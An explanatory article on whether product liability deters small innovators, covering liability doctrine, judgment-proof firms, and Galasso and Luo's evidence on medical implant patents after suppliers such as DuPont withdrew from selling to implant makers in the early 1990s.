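# Does product liability deter small innovators? The evidence, and what it implies for small AI developers

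## What is product liability, and why might it affect small firms differently?

Product liability is the legal duty of makers and sellers to pay for harm caused by a defective product. Someone injured by a faulty machine can sue for medical bills, lost earnings, damaged property and pain. In the United States, the rules come mainly from the states and differ between them. An injured person can generally sue the manufacturer, the distributor or the shop. *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Keenan, Graham and Berglund, 2026) notes that this is true even if the business being sued didn't know about the defect.

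Consumer advocates value product liability lawsuits because they compensate injured people and give firms a reason to make safer goods. Manufacturers and their insurers reply that many awards are unwarranted or excessive. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014), a legal overview for the US Congress, traces federal concern to the 1970s. In 1977 a government task force reported that the cost of liability insurance had risen so steeply that small businesses had trouble getting coverage.

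Part of this dispute concerns small innovators, meaning small or new firms that bring out new products. Some people fear that liability exposure has a chilling effect on these firms, reducing market entry, research or product launches. Exposure means everything a firm can expect to pay because of liability, including damages, settlements, legal fees and insurance premiums. People now have the same fear about small firms that build products on other companies' AI models, though most of the evidence comes from older industries.

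### What an injured person has to prove

Under negligence, a maker pays only if it was careless. Courts usually judge carelessness by weighing the cost of an extra precaution against the harm it would have prevented. Under strict liability, a maker pays for harm from a defect even if it was careful. The Supreme Court of California adopted strict liability in 1963, in the case of a man hit by a flying piece of wood while using a power tool, and most American courts followed during the 1960s and 1970s.

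Even under strict product liability, the victim must prove a defect, as Geistfeld (1997) points out in *Products Liability*, an encyclopedia entry on the economics of the subject. Much therefore depends on what counts as a defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in a particular unit that departs from its own design, like the one cigarette lighter in a batch whose safety latch falls off. A warning defect is missing or inadequate information about a danger. A design defect is in the product's plan, so every unit shares it.

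The American Law Institute, a body of legal scholars, judges, and lawyers, drafted an influential definition of design defect, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*. A design is defective when "a reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks and without it the product is not reasonably safe. To apply this test, a court must compare the cost of the safer design with the harm it would avoid, which is very close to deciding whether the maker was careless. According to the Congressional Research Service, many courts now make this comparison while still calling the standard strict liability. In one of its examples, a machine injured a worker's hand while he was loading it. His employer later fitted a guard around the machine, and the appeals court revived his design claim against the manufacturer.

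Design claims pose the greatest risk to innovators. They are the most common type of product claim, and losing one can force a maker to change or withdraw a whole product line, which is the entire business of a firm with one product.

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a victim must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but does not have to prove that the maker was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

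Legislatures and courts have several ways of cutting a firm's exposure:

- Preemption blocks lawsuits under state law where federal law takes precedence, as when the US Supreme Court, in a June 2026 ruling that Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, describes, barred claims over a missing cancer warning on a pesticide label that the federal regulator had approved without one.
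- A statute of repose ends a maker's liability a fixed number of years after the product was sold, 18 years in the case of small aircraft.
- A no-fault fund pays victims who prove neither carelessness nor a defect, and a law that Congress passed in 1986 requires most Americans with vaccine injuries to claim from such a fund before they can sue.
- Immunity protects a class of firms from a class of claims, such as claims against gun makers over the criminal misuse of their guns.
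- Damage caps limit what a court can award, typically for pain and suffering or as punishment.
- Contract disclaimers limit what a seller owes its buyers, although New York's commercial code, in the text that the New York State Senate publishes, presumes such a limit unconscionable when a consumer good injures someone, and the European Union directive gives it no force at all against an injured person.

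### Why liability could keep small firms out

Much of the cost of a lawsuit does not depend on the defendant's size. A case about a product's design needs lawyers and expert engineers whether the maker sells a thousand units or a million, and it takes up managers' time. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, list the distraction and stress of long proceedings among the reasons a firm being sued might release fewer products. They add that a redesign can serve as evidence that the original was defective, so lawyers advise caution about improving a product during a case. Their data cover 45 leading medical device firms, but the same reasoning applies more strongly to a firm with a single product and only one manager who understands it.

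A small firm also cannot spread risk across many products. A company with hundreds of products can expect a fairly steady flow of claims and budget for them. A company with one product will probably face no serious claim for years, and may then face one that ruins it. Insurance replaces this risk with a regular premium, but the premium exceeds the expected loss by an amount called the loading.

Geistfeld gives two reasons for a large loading in this branch of insurance. First, it is expensive to litigate whether the product caused the injury and how much to award for pain and lost future earnings. Second, insurers must price events far ahead. A typical policy covers injuries that occur during the policy year, but the lawsuit may end many years later, under law that has changed in the meantime. In a survey, actuaries and underwriters said they charge more when they are unsure how likely or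 how large a loss is. This presumably applies to a new product from a new firm with no record of claims.

### Why liability could draw small firms in

Having few assets has the opposite effect. A firm is judgment-proof if its assets are smaller than the damages it could owe, so bankruptcy caps its loss. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment exactly like a $30,000 one. Because others bear part of the cost, such a person takes up risky activities too readily and spends too little on preventing accidents.

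In Shavell's model of strict liability, firms with very few assets take no care, and above that level care rises with wealth. Negligence gives a stronger incentive because a careful firm escapes liability entirely, whereas under strict liability taking care only lowers the odds of having to pay. Firms therefore begin to take proper care at a lower level of wealth under negligence.

The cap on losses also weakens the case for buying insurance. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1m of harm. Without insurance, that person expects to pay $1,000. Cover of $500,000 would cost $5,000 even if the insurer charged only enough to cover expected claims, and most of that premium would go towards losses the person could never have paid. A firm with few assets will therefore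 often go without insurance if it is optional. If it does insure, it has good reason to take precautions when the insurer can observe them and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise, the cover weakens whatever incentive the firm had to take them.

van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, carry the argument from the single firm to the industry. Small firms can escape large claims through bankruptcy, which keeps down their cost of finance and gives them an edge over bigger rivals in hazardous trades. Larger companies can copy them by splitting up. The share of ocean-going tankers trading in the United States that belonged to single-ship companies rose from 29.6% in 1980 to 45.5% in 1991, and Congress removed the effective limits on liability for oil spills in 1990. The figures suit the theory, but they span a decade in which much else could have moved them.

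Beard argued in a much-cited 1990 analysis that poor firms might take enough care, or even too much. If an accident bankrupts a firm, the firm would have lost the money it spent on safety anyway, so a dollar of safety effectively costs it less than a dollar. Van 't Veld and colleagues reply that shareholders who foresee bankruptcy will take spare cash out as dividends rather than leave it in the firm to be lost, so a dollar of safety costs them a full dollar. That reply fits a young company badly if it has to keep its investors' cash to pay next year's salaries. But the saving is tiny in any case when accidents are rare. With a 1% chance of disaster, it is about one cent per dollar.

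A better reason for doubt is that the victims may be the firm's own customers. If they understand the risk, they will pay less for a dangerous product, so even a firm with no assets gains by making it safer. Shavell therefore thinks that requiring firms to hold assets or insurance tends to do harm in such markets. Geistfeld thinks buyers are more likely to underestimate rare risks than to understand them, because they mostly encounter products that work. The judgment-proof problem should then be worst where products injure bystanders or have dangers that buyers cannot see.

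### One product, three firms

Suppose a firm is strictly liable for any harm its product causes. The product earns $0.9m before liability costs and has a 2% chance of causing $50m of harm, so the expected harm is $1m. Spending $0.3m on safety would halve that chance and reduce the expected harm to $0.5m. On average, society would lose $0.1m from the product without the safety spending and gain $0.1m with it.

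| Firm | What it does | Result for the firm | Result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm that can pay any claim | Enters and pays for safety | 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.5 = +$0.1m | +$0.1m |
| Uninsured firm with $3m of assets | Enters without safety | 0.9 − 2% of 3 = +$0.84m | 0.9 − 1.0 = −$0.1m |
| Fully insured small firm, premium 30% above expected loss | Stays out | 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.65 = −$0.05m if it entered safely | Forgoes +$0.1m, insurer's overheads aside |

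The large firm spends $0.3m on safety because doing so saves it $0.5m. The uninsured small firm doesn't, because the same spending would save it only $30,000, or 1% of its assets. The insured small firm is better off not entering the market, since it would lose money with the safety spending and lose more without it, when its premium would be $1.3m. The two small firms differ only in their insurance, but one enters without spending on safety and the other stays out.

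Small changes in the assumptions would alter these results. With an insurance loading below 20%, the insured firm would enter the market. An uninsured firm would start paying for safety once its assets passed $30m. Under negligence that threshold drops to $15m, because a careful firm owes nothing, as Shavell's argument implies. If courts applied negligence without error, the insured firm could also enter profitably, spending the $0.3m on safety, facing no liability and keeping $0.6m. Since many American courts judge designs by something close to negligence, the main deterrents for a careful small firm should be the cost of defending itself and the chance of a mistaken verdict. Geistfeld considers such mistakes a real danger in design cases, where judges and juries have to settle difficult engineering questions.

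In the example, going uninsured pays $0.84m and insuring pays nothing. A small firm may still insure because its owners have a good deal to lose, or because a customer, an investor or a statute requires it. Without such a requirement, the theory predicts too many small firms taking too little care. A chilling effect is likely mainly when insurance is required. The models in Shavell's 2005 article assume insurance without any loading, so they don't cover the kind of deterrence in the table's last row. They do show that a duty to insure can shut people out of a worthwhile activity if they cannot raise the premium, though a firm that can borrow against its future profits avoids this problem.

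Liability may speed up or slow down innovation, even at a firm that can pay every claim. Lawsuits make an old product less profitable and may make buyers willing to pay more for a safe one, and both give the firm reason to launch a replacement sooner. But Galasso and Luo point out that lawsuits are also costly and that a safer product can be difficult to make. They conclude that theory cannot determine the net effect.

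### What counts as deterrence

Researchers have measured deterrence by counting the firms that enter or leave a market, adding up research spending, and counting patents or product launches. Galasso and Luo count patents and track launches through device makers' applications to the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator. These measures can disagree. A firm that is being sued may keep patenting inventions that it is afraid to sell, and the harm would not show up in a patent count. Liability may also increase research spending if firms put the money into safer designs.

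Entry counts can also mislead. A rule that kept out the uninsured firm in the example would reduce the number of entrants by one and look like deterrence, although society would be $0.1m better off. Researchers need injury data as well as entry counts to distinguish the loss of a useful product from the loss of a dangerous one.

Liability law seldom changes for everyone at once, so many researchers use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group subject to a new rule with the change in a similar group that is not. In an earlier study, for example, Galasso and Luo compared device patenting in states that had reduced doctors' liability with patenting in states that had not. This comparison isolates the law's effect only if patenting in the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

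## What do studies across many industries find?

Among large American manufacturers in the 1980s, those with higher liability costs did more research on average, the opposite of what we would expect if liability generally held innovation back.

### Research spending at large manufacturers

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared manufacturers' liability costs with the new products they introduced and with their research intensity, meaning research and development spending as a share of sales. According to *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016), the study covered large firms in many industries from 1984 to 1987 and measured liability by the cost of product liability insurance. At the sample mean, liability costs raised research intensity by 15%, for example from $2.00 to $2.30 per $100 of sales.

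At low and moderate levels of liability costs, higher costs went with more research and more new products, but at very high levels they went with less of both. Ten industry groups were at or near the point where the relationship reversed in the mid-1980s. Liability costs had a stronger effect on research into products than on research into the processes that make them. Viscusi and Moore think this fits the growing importance in American courts of design defects, which companies can address with better designs.

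Liability can both encourage and discourage innovation. When the recruitment firm Egon Zehnder International surveyed 101 senior executives at the largest listed American companies in 1987, over half said their companies had increased research spending because of liability, and about a fifth said their companies had decided against introducing a new product.

Not every study agrees with the average result. *The impact of changing liability standards on new product introduction*, which uses industry totals, reports that both research spending and product launches fell as producers' liability rose. Launches fell partly because lawsuits and insurance raised production costs, and partly because firms did less research. Like samples of large firms, industry totals don't show how small firms were affected.

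Viscusi was pessimistic when he reviewed the evidence in 2012. His earlier study with Moore, which measured innovation differently, had found the same rise and fall. It had found too that industries with rapid technological change or many patents had high liability costs relative to sales, which he takes as a sign that courts dislike novelty. He also doubts that all the extra products at moderate liability costs are worth having, since nobody knows whether buyers would pay for the added safety.

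The link between patents and liability costs is a problem for the 15% figure, because innovative firms may attract more claims. Viscusi, Moore and Albright (1994), in *A Statistical Profile of Pharmaceutical Industry Liability, 1976-1989*, compared 18 drug companies with 438 other manufacturers. The drug companies spent roughly three times as large a share of their sales on research, and federal product liability awards against them in 1986 were about ten times as large relative to sales. Viscusi and colleagues conclude that innovation and liability affect each other. A comparison between firms can therefore make liability appear to cause research that companies would have done anyway. The downturn at very high costs is harder to explain this way, though mature industries with dangerous products and little research could produce it.

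Even if the 15% is causal, it describes large firms. Suppose a lawsuit costs $200,000 to defend. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $1bn of sales and 10% for a company with $2m. The same claim could leave the large company on the rising part of Viscusi and Moore's curve and put the small one far beyond the turning point. The large company can also spread the cost of a safer design over many more units. A sample of existing firms also leaves out people whom liability discouraged from starting one, so it misses the kind of deterrence that matters most for new firms.

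### Device patents where doctors faced less liability

Many American states have capped the damages that patients can win for pain and suffering. States adopted these caps at different times, and some later dropped them, which gives researchers something closer to an experiment. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that medical device patenting fell significantly in states that limited health care providers' liability.

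In their 2016 draft, Galasso and Luo grouped patents applied for from 1985 to 2005 by year and by the first inventor's home state. Twenty-five states changed their rules in that time. When a state had a cap in force, its device patenting was about 14% lower, or roughly four fewer patents a year at the median. In the states that had patented the most devices, the gap began to matter after five or six years and then grew. When the caps in Texas and Ohio lapsed, patenting there rose relative to comparison states.

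Protecting doctors from liability can discourage inventors because liability affects which devices doctors want to buy. In Galasso and Luo's model, a doctor values a device at its benefit to the patient minus its risk of a bad outcome times the harm a malpractice claim does to the doctor. Even an insured doctor suffers some of that harm, through lost time, stress and damage to reputation. The figures below are illustrative.

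| Device | Benefit | Risk | Value to doctor if a claim costs 0.4 | Value to doctor if a claim costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing device | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| New device, safer but slightly less beneficial | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| New device, riskier but more beneficial | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

When claims are expensive, the doctor buys the safer new device and rejects the riskier one. A cap that makes claims cheap reverses both choices. Liability therefore discourages inventors of risky, effective devices and creates a market for inventors of safe ones. Either effect can be larger in the model. The fall in patents under caps suggests that, for devices as a whole, the demand for safer products mattered more.

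Other patterns in the data support this account. About one in five surgeons and orthopaedic specialists faces a malpractice claim each year, and patenting in their fields dropped sharply under caps. Galasso and Luo found no significant change in dentistry and optics, where claims are rare, or in measuring instruments outside medicine. Using later citations to judge patent quality, they found that caps reduced patents of middling quality but not the best or the worst. This fits the model, because doctors will buy an outstanding device and refuse a useless one whatever the law.

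Two results bear on small innovators. Galasso and Luo still found a fall in patenting after removing the ten largest patent holders, so it was not due to the biggest companies alone. About 19% of device patents between 1990 and 1996 had a doctor among the inventors, and the estimated fall was twice as large for those patents as for the rest. Some of these doctors presumably worked with large manufacturers, so the second result is only a rough guide to how independent inventors responded.

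However, the study measures the effect of liability that falls on a product's buyers, not its maker. Galasso and Luo note that federal law blocks many state claims against makers of devices that the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed, so changes in state law reached those companies mainly through their customers. A small firm that sells a safer tool to professionals who fear lawsuits may benefit from its customers' liability, but the result is much weaker evidence about a firm that fears being sued itself.

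### Small firms in hazardous industries

Patent counts miss the many small firms that never patent, so evidence on firm entry is also useful. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that cause disease years after exposure and lead to very large damages. The delay gives a company time to hand its dangerous work to a small firm with few assets, which may no longer exist when the victims sue. In a regression analysis of small-firm entry into the US economy between 1967 and 1980, they found more entry in hazardous sectors. They interpreted this as a way of avoiding liability, which the judgment-proof argument predicts.

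In a 1991 article, *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, Hansmann and Kraakman accepted this interpretation and described similar behaviour elsewhere. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, for example, Shell announced plans to use independent contractors to carry its crude oil. They also pointed out that Ringleb and Wiggins do not report how many of the new small firms were subsidiaries of larger ones. This matters for small innovators because a subsidiary that a chemical company sets up to hold its riskiest plant counts as a new small firm, even though nobody has started a business. The hazards in Ringleb and Wiggins's study were also mainly toxic substances that made workers ill, rather than defective products that injured customers.

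Hamilton's *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules* (1998) challenged the inference by showing that higher liability can bring in new firms even when every firm can pay every claim. In his model, identical firms compete, and each chooses how much to produce and how safe to be. Higher liability changes the size at which a firm's average cost is lowest. If damages grow faster than output, that size shrinks. Total sales fall a little because the price rises, but each firm's output may fall by much more, leaving room for new firms.

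The number of firms rises when

(ε − 1) × η/ξ > expected damages ÷ revenue

Here ε is the rise in damages from one more unit of output divided by the rise in average damages per unit. η measures how sharply the price rises when the industry produces less, and ξ measures how quickly the damages from an extra unit grow as a firm gets bigger. Entry is therefore more likely when expected damages are small compared with sales, which is also when bankruptcy is least likely.

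Hamilton works through a case in which the damages after an accident have a fixed part and a part that grows with the square of the firm's output. Putting numbers into it shows how much depends on which part increases.¹ 

| | Output per firm | Chance of an accident | Price | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1.0 | 5.0% | 0.20 | 80 |
| Part that grows with output rises fourfold | 0.5 | 3.5% | 0.28 | 143 |
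| Fixed part rises fourfold | 2.0 | 3.5% | 0.28 | 36 |

¹ The price is 1 minus 0.01 times the industry's total output. Both parts of the damages formula start at 1, and making one unit costs 0.005 divided by the chance of an accident.

Price and safety are the same in both cases, but the number of firms nearly doubles in one and falls by more than half in the other. Hamilton argues that a rise in small firms therefore does not prove that any firm is avoiding liability. His model also shows how liability could drive out solvent small firms. The cost of a legal defence resembles the fixed part. Hamilton (2000) later extended the analysis to markets with limited competition, where small firms with high costs are likely to enter when average damage rises with the industry's output.

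### Chemical spills under strict liability

Evidence on accidents can help distinguish between these explanations. In Hamilton's model, higher liability makes every firm safer. If companies are instead moving dangerous work to small firms that cannot pay damages, those firms should have more than their share of accidents. The best evidence comes from chemical spills, where the liability is for cleaning up pollution rather than for defective products.

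Alberini and Austin (1998), in *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, analysed spills reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency from 1987 to 1995. Federal law already made polluters strictly liable for the most contaminated sites, but states set their own rules for the others. The number of states with strict liability rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 by 1995. In the simplest comparisons, states with strict liability generally had 30% to 70% more spills than expected for their level of industrial activity.

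Under strict liability, small plants appeared to cause a disproportionate share of acid, ammonia and chlorine spills. Alberini and Austin defined small plants as those with fewer than 20 employees, which made up about two-thirds of all manufacturing sites but only about 2% of the value of shipments. For a group of industrial solvents, the type of liability did not help explain spills once they had accounted for the number of plants and the mix of industries.

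This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The spill records rarely identify the company responsible, so Alberini and Austin had to infer the role of small plants from the number of spills in states with many small plants. They also had no data on assets, and a plant with 15 workers may belong to a very large company.

States with serious spills may adopt strict liability because of them, which would make the law look harmful even if it worked. In a second study, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin (1999) therefore modelled each state's choice of law together with the law's effect on spills. Strict liability appeared to reduce the severity of spills only when they did this. They still found signs that companies were passing riskier processes to smaller firms, and concluded that the practice was probably widespread.

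Their best-known example is Kepone, a pesticide. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Life Sciences bought its raw materials from Allied and sold the finished pesticide back. Kepone dust covered the factory floor, and both companies discharged the chemical illegally into the James River. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8m, but the company was worth $32 by then and never paid.

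The spill studies favour the avoidance explanation for at least some small firms in hazardous trades, though they don't show how many of the entrants Ringleb and Wiggins counted fit that explanation. They also show how much a result can change when researchers account for why a law was passed. This is less of a concern for Galasso and Luo's study, because most of the damage caps they examined applied to injury lawsuits in general, and there is little sign that legislatures passed them in response to events in medicine.

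Evidence on accidental deaths is less favourable to liability. Viscusi cites work by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who found that from 1981 to 2000, states that capped damages for pain and suffering or limited product liability had fewer non-traffic accidental deaths. They estimate that tort reform saved a net 24,000 lives. Because states choose these laws, the estimate depends on how well the study separates the effects of the reforms from other differences between the states.

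### What an average can hide

These studies give little support to the idea that higher liability always reduces innovation. A legislature that cut liability for every manufacturer could not count on more research in return, and the device patents suggest that protecting a product's users from liability can even reduce research.

That conclusion could hold even if liability seriously harmed small firms. Suppose large companies account for 90% of an industry's research spending and small ones for the rest. If liability led the large companies to spend 15% more and the small ones to halve their spending, the industry's total would still rise by 8.5%, and a researcher looking only at the total would conclude that liability encouraged innovation.

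Entry counts can similarly hide harm if subsidiaries and uninsured firms enter an industry while independent firms that have to buy insurance stay out. Detecting this requires evidence from a particular industry, ideally one where liability rose suddenly for reasons unrelated to the small firms' own conduct. In the American medical implant industry, suppliers' liability risk surged in this way, and *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found a large fall in implant innovation afterward.

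## What happened to small implant makers when their suppliers feared lawsuits?

Companies that make medical implants, such as artificial hips, heart valves and pacemakers, are often small. They buy plastics, silicone and metals from much larger companies that sell the same materials to carmakers and textile mills. In the early 1990s several of these suppliers stopped selling to implant makers, after patients sued one of the suppliers, DuPont, over a jaw implant it had neither designed nor made.

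### Five cents of Teflon

The implant came from Vitek, a Texas company that Charles Homsy founded in 1969. Homsy, a chemical engineer, had worked on Teflon at DuPont but could not interest the company in medical uses for it. The Oregon Court of Appeals described his dealings with DuPont in *Hoyt v. Vitek, Inc* (1995). When Homsy ordered 60 pounds of Teflon resin in 1967, DuPont replied that it did not make the material for medical use and pointed him to research in which worn Teflon implants had caused severe reactions. It sold him the resin only on condition that he take full responsibility for the consequences. He signed a similar disclaimer for Vitek in 1977.

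In 1986 DuPont considered a partnership with Vitek and decided against it. Its experts doubted that the implants worked well in bone and joints. They also made the judgment-proof argument, that Vitek's technology might suit a small firm but could bring "too great a liability exposure" for a company with deeper pockets.

In 1983 Vitek began selling a ready-shaped implant for the joint between the jaw and skull, and surgeons took to it quickly. Over the next few years many of the implants broke up, and the body's reaction to the Teflon particles wore away the surrounding bone. Vitek lost its first lawsuit in 1989, according to *Woman's 35 years of pain*, an article in the dental trade publication DrBicuspid. In January 1990 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Vitek to warn surgeons against implanting any more, and in June the company filed for bankruptcy.

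Patients could then collect little from Vitek. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Vitek's bankruptcy produced a $22m settlement fund for 2,300 claimants, an average of less than $10,000 each. Many patients therefore sued DuPont. In their study of implants, Galasso and Luo count 651 lawsuits, involving 1,605 patients and spouses in more than 40 states. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company had earned a few thousand dollars in total from the implants.

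The courts sided with DuPont because Teflon was not defective in itself. It worked well in frying pans, pipe linings and some other medical products, and Vitek alone had decided to put it in a joint that grinds. The Oregon judges cited a standard legal example: the maker of pig iron is unlikely to be liable for a tricycle that somebody else builds badly from it. Another court reasoned that a duty to warn patients would force a supplier to employ an expert in every customer's line of business.

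Galasso and Luo write that DuPont eventually won every case that went to trial, but it lost at least one at first. An Oregon court awarded $468,000 to a patient, Judy Hoyt, because DuPont had not warned consumers, and DuPont planned to appeal, according to *DuPont*, a news item in the device industry newsletter The Gray Sheet. The award presumably did not stand, since the House Judiciary Committee wrote in its report *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (1998) that it could not find a single final judgment against a supplier of implant materials.

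DuPont took ten years to win the lawsuits. Galasso and Luo put the cost at over $40m, or about $61,000 per lawsuit, while the committee's report puts it at "several million dollars". Even the lower figure is roughly a thousand times what DuPont had earned from the implants.

### The suppliers leave

At about the same time, women who blamed silicone breast implants for joint soreness and body pain were suing the makers and their suppliers, including Dow Chemical and General Electric. Until then, large chemical companies had a policy of not withholding materials from medicine, although they made almost no money from it. Implant makers spent about 0.005% as much on polymers as other industries did.

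Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. In January 1993 DuPont wrote to its customers that it would phase out such sales within about a year. Makers of temporary implants could still buy, but only directly from DuPont and under a contract with "specific business risk management requirements". DuPont also withdrew permission to cite its master files, the technical documents that suppliers submit to the FDA and device makers cite when applying for approval. Even a customer with leftover stock would therefore have lost the use of those documents in its applications.

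In a survey for the device makers' trade association, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the rest demanded strong indemnities (promises by the buyer to cover the supplier's liability costs) and proof, before any sale, that the buyer had the insurance and assets to keep those promises. Vitek's failure explains why they wanted proof. Homsy had twice accepted full responsibility in writing, but this gave DuPont no protection once his company was bankrupt.

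A start-up can sign an indemnity, but it cannot easily prove that it could pay. Kenneth Kent, a cardiologist, made this point at a 1997 hearing recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1997* (1997). He said nearly all the newer devices came from small start-ups. In his field, a doctor or scientist with an idea would raise some venture capital and buy a few plastics and metals wherever they could. Many such firms, he said, could not indemnify a supplier as a company like Pfizer might.

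### Why suppliers didn't just charge more

An implant maker would have paid far more than five cents for a material it couldn't do without, so it is not obvious why suppliers left instead of raising their prices. Galasso and Luo modeled this choice. In their model, a supplier makes one material at no cost and sells it to implant makers and to a much larger group of other industries. The material's value to an implant maker, after the maker's own development costs, varies across makers from zero to a maximum set at 1. Each unit sold for implants brings the supplier an expected liability cost, *l*, which includes legal fees and the nuisance of being sued.

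The supplier chooses the price *p* that maximises (*p* − *l*)(1 − *p*), its margin times the share of implant makers willing to buy. The best price is (1 + *l*)/2, so the supplier passes on half of any rise in liability. Once *l* reaches 1, no buyer would pay enough to cover it, and the supplier stops selling. The formula gives the following results.

| Expected liability per unit | Price | Share of implant makers that buy | Supplier's profit from implants |
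|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 30% | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 1 or more | No sale | 0% | 0 |

If the supplier's other markets are 20,000 times as large as the implant market, which matches the 0.005% figure, giving up implants costs it only 0.005% of its profit. It has almost as much reason as before to invent better polymers. But the implant makers lose everything that depended on the material, even though nobody sues them in the model.

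Suppliers had further reasons to leave early. It was difficult to charge implant makers a special price, because suppliers often sold through wholesalers and an implant maker could buy from another customer. Writing a separate contract with each small buyer cost more than the sales were worth. Suppliers and implant makers also had to agree on how risky an implant was, and after Vitek nobody was sure. Big companies may also attract more lawsuits because they can pay, in which case a supplier's success in other markets would make its small medical business riskier.

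The model doesn't distinguish firms by size. The implant makers that drop out first are those for whom the material is worth least. Small firms suffer more only if suppliers ask for guarantees that small firms can't give. Galasso and Luo expect suppliers to withdraw in a similar way where large companies sell a general-purpose input to many small innovators who might go bankrupt, and where harm is too hard to predict for a contract to cover it fully. They mention artificial intelligence as one possible example.

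### The fall in implant patents

To measure the effect, Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. The US patent office sorts inventions into narrow subclasses, such as artificial vocal cords. Galasso and Luo identified implant patents with a text search and counted a subclass as an implant subclass if at least 80% of its patents were for implants. About a tenth of the 2,696 subclasses qualified. They left out jaw and breast implants, the products that had failed, so the results describe makers of other implants who were affected by lawsuits over other companies' products.

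After 1990, implant patenting fell by 0.56 patents per subclass per year relative to other devices, according to Galasso and Luo's 2019 manuscript. The average would otherwise have been 1.54, so patenting was 36% lower than it would have been without the fall. Patenting in implants and other devices had moved together before 1990. The gap then widened each year, and by 1995 it was about four times as large as in 1990. The abstract of their 2022 article reports the same pattern without giving the percentage.

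Companies moving their researchers from implants to other devices probably explains at most a small part of the gap. Only about 7% of patent owners worked in both areas, and leaving them out reduced the estimate by 17%. Comparing implants with drugs instead of other devices also showed a large fall.

As the model predicts, Galasso and Luo found no significant change in patenting for the plastics that implant makers had trouble buying, such as silicone and polyurethane, compared with other chemicals. DuPont's patenting in those materials also held up. Someone who studied only the companies being sued would have concluded that the lawsuits did not harm innovation.

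### Small and large inventors

Galasso and Luo also split the patents by how many device patents each owner had obtained over the period. Each percentage below is a group's estimated fall divided by that group's average.

| Owner's device patents, 1985–1995 | Share of all patents | Fall per subclass per year | Fall as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 50% | 0.170 | 21% |
| 5 to 40 | 25% | 0.113 | 30% |
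| More than 40 | 25% | 0.150 | 38% |
| The 16 largest owners | 10% | 0.046 | 28% |
| The 6 largest owners | 5% | 0.015 | 18% |

The six largest owners had the smallest fall. Galasso and Luo suggest that these companies could afford to insure and indemnify their remaining suppliers, buy from abroad, or develop devices that used other materials. But owners with one to four patents had nearly as small a fall, and the largest was among those with more than 40, so these numbers don't show that the smallest inventors suffered most.

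The figures by size are also a poor guide to small manufacturers. About 30% of patents had no company attached, and Galasso and Luo placed those in the smallest group, where they make up more than half. Many presumably belonged to individuals, such as surgeons, who never made a device and never needed to buy polymer. Patenting by small firms that did make devices could have fallen by much more than 21%. In addition, the first three groups cover every patent, so their falls should add up to the overall 0.56, but they add up to 0.43. The split by size is therefore less reliable than the 36%.

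### Was it really the suppliers?

Galasso and Luo checked whether patients who had read about failed jaw implants had begun refusing implants of all kinds, which would also have discouraged inventors. In hospital records for 32 procedures from 1987 to 1995, operations involving implants did not fall relative to others. The data are coarse, but a drop in demand large enough to cut patenting by a third should have been visible.

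Device makers' own fear of lawsuits is harder to rule out, because after Vitek any implant maker could imagine its customers suing. When Galasso and Luo excluded heart valves and pacemakers, which had the most reports of harm, the fall became larger. Their main test compares American companies with foreign ones, which also faced American courts when they sold in the United States but could more easily buy from suppliers elsewhere. A bigger fall among American companies would therefore point to the supply of materials as the cause.

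American companies' implant patenting fell by about 0.45 patents per subclass per year, compared with 0.11 for foreign companies. Part of that difference arose because American companies had about two and a half times as many patents to begin with. In proportion, the foreign drop was still substantial, at about three-fifths the size of the American one. Foreign inventors' patenting in Britain, France and Germany showed no such drop, so something about the American market seems to have discouraged them, and it may well have been the fear of being sued there.

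The timing also suggests more than one cause. Implant patenting was already lower in 1990, or in 1991 if only American companies are counted, but Dow did not leave until 1992 and DuPont announced its exit in 1993. Some inventors may have seen the shortage coming, since lawsuits naming DuPont rose from 17 in 1989 to 55 in 1990, but the early fall could equally reflect inventors' own fear of being sued. The widening gap after 1992 fits the supply explanation better. Galasso and Luo describe the suppliers' withdrawal as an important cause but not necessarily the only one. The 36% is best read as the effect of the whole episode, of which the suppliers caused a large but uncertain part.

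Some people doubted that there was a shortage. The FDA said, in a letter in the record of the House committee's 1997 hearing, that other silicone suppliers had replaced Dow Corning and that no critical product had disappeared. At the same hearing, Congressman Jerrold Nadler read a 1994 warning that the supply of Dacron, a polyester used in implants, could run out within 18 months. Kent conceded that the timing had been "probably a little wrong" but insisted that stockpiles would run out that year.

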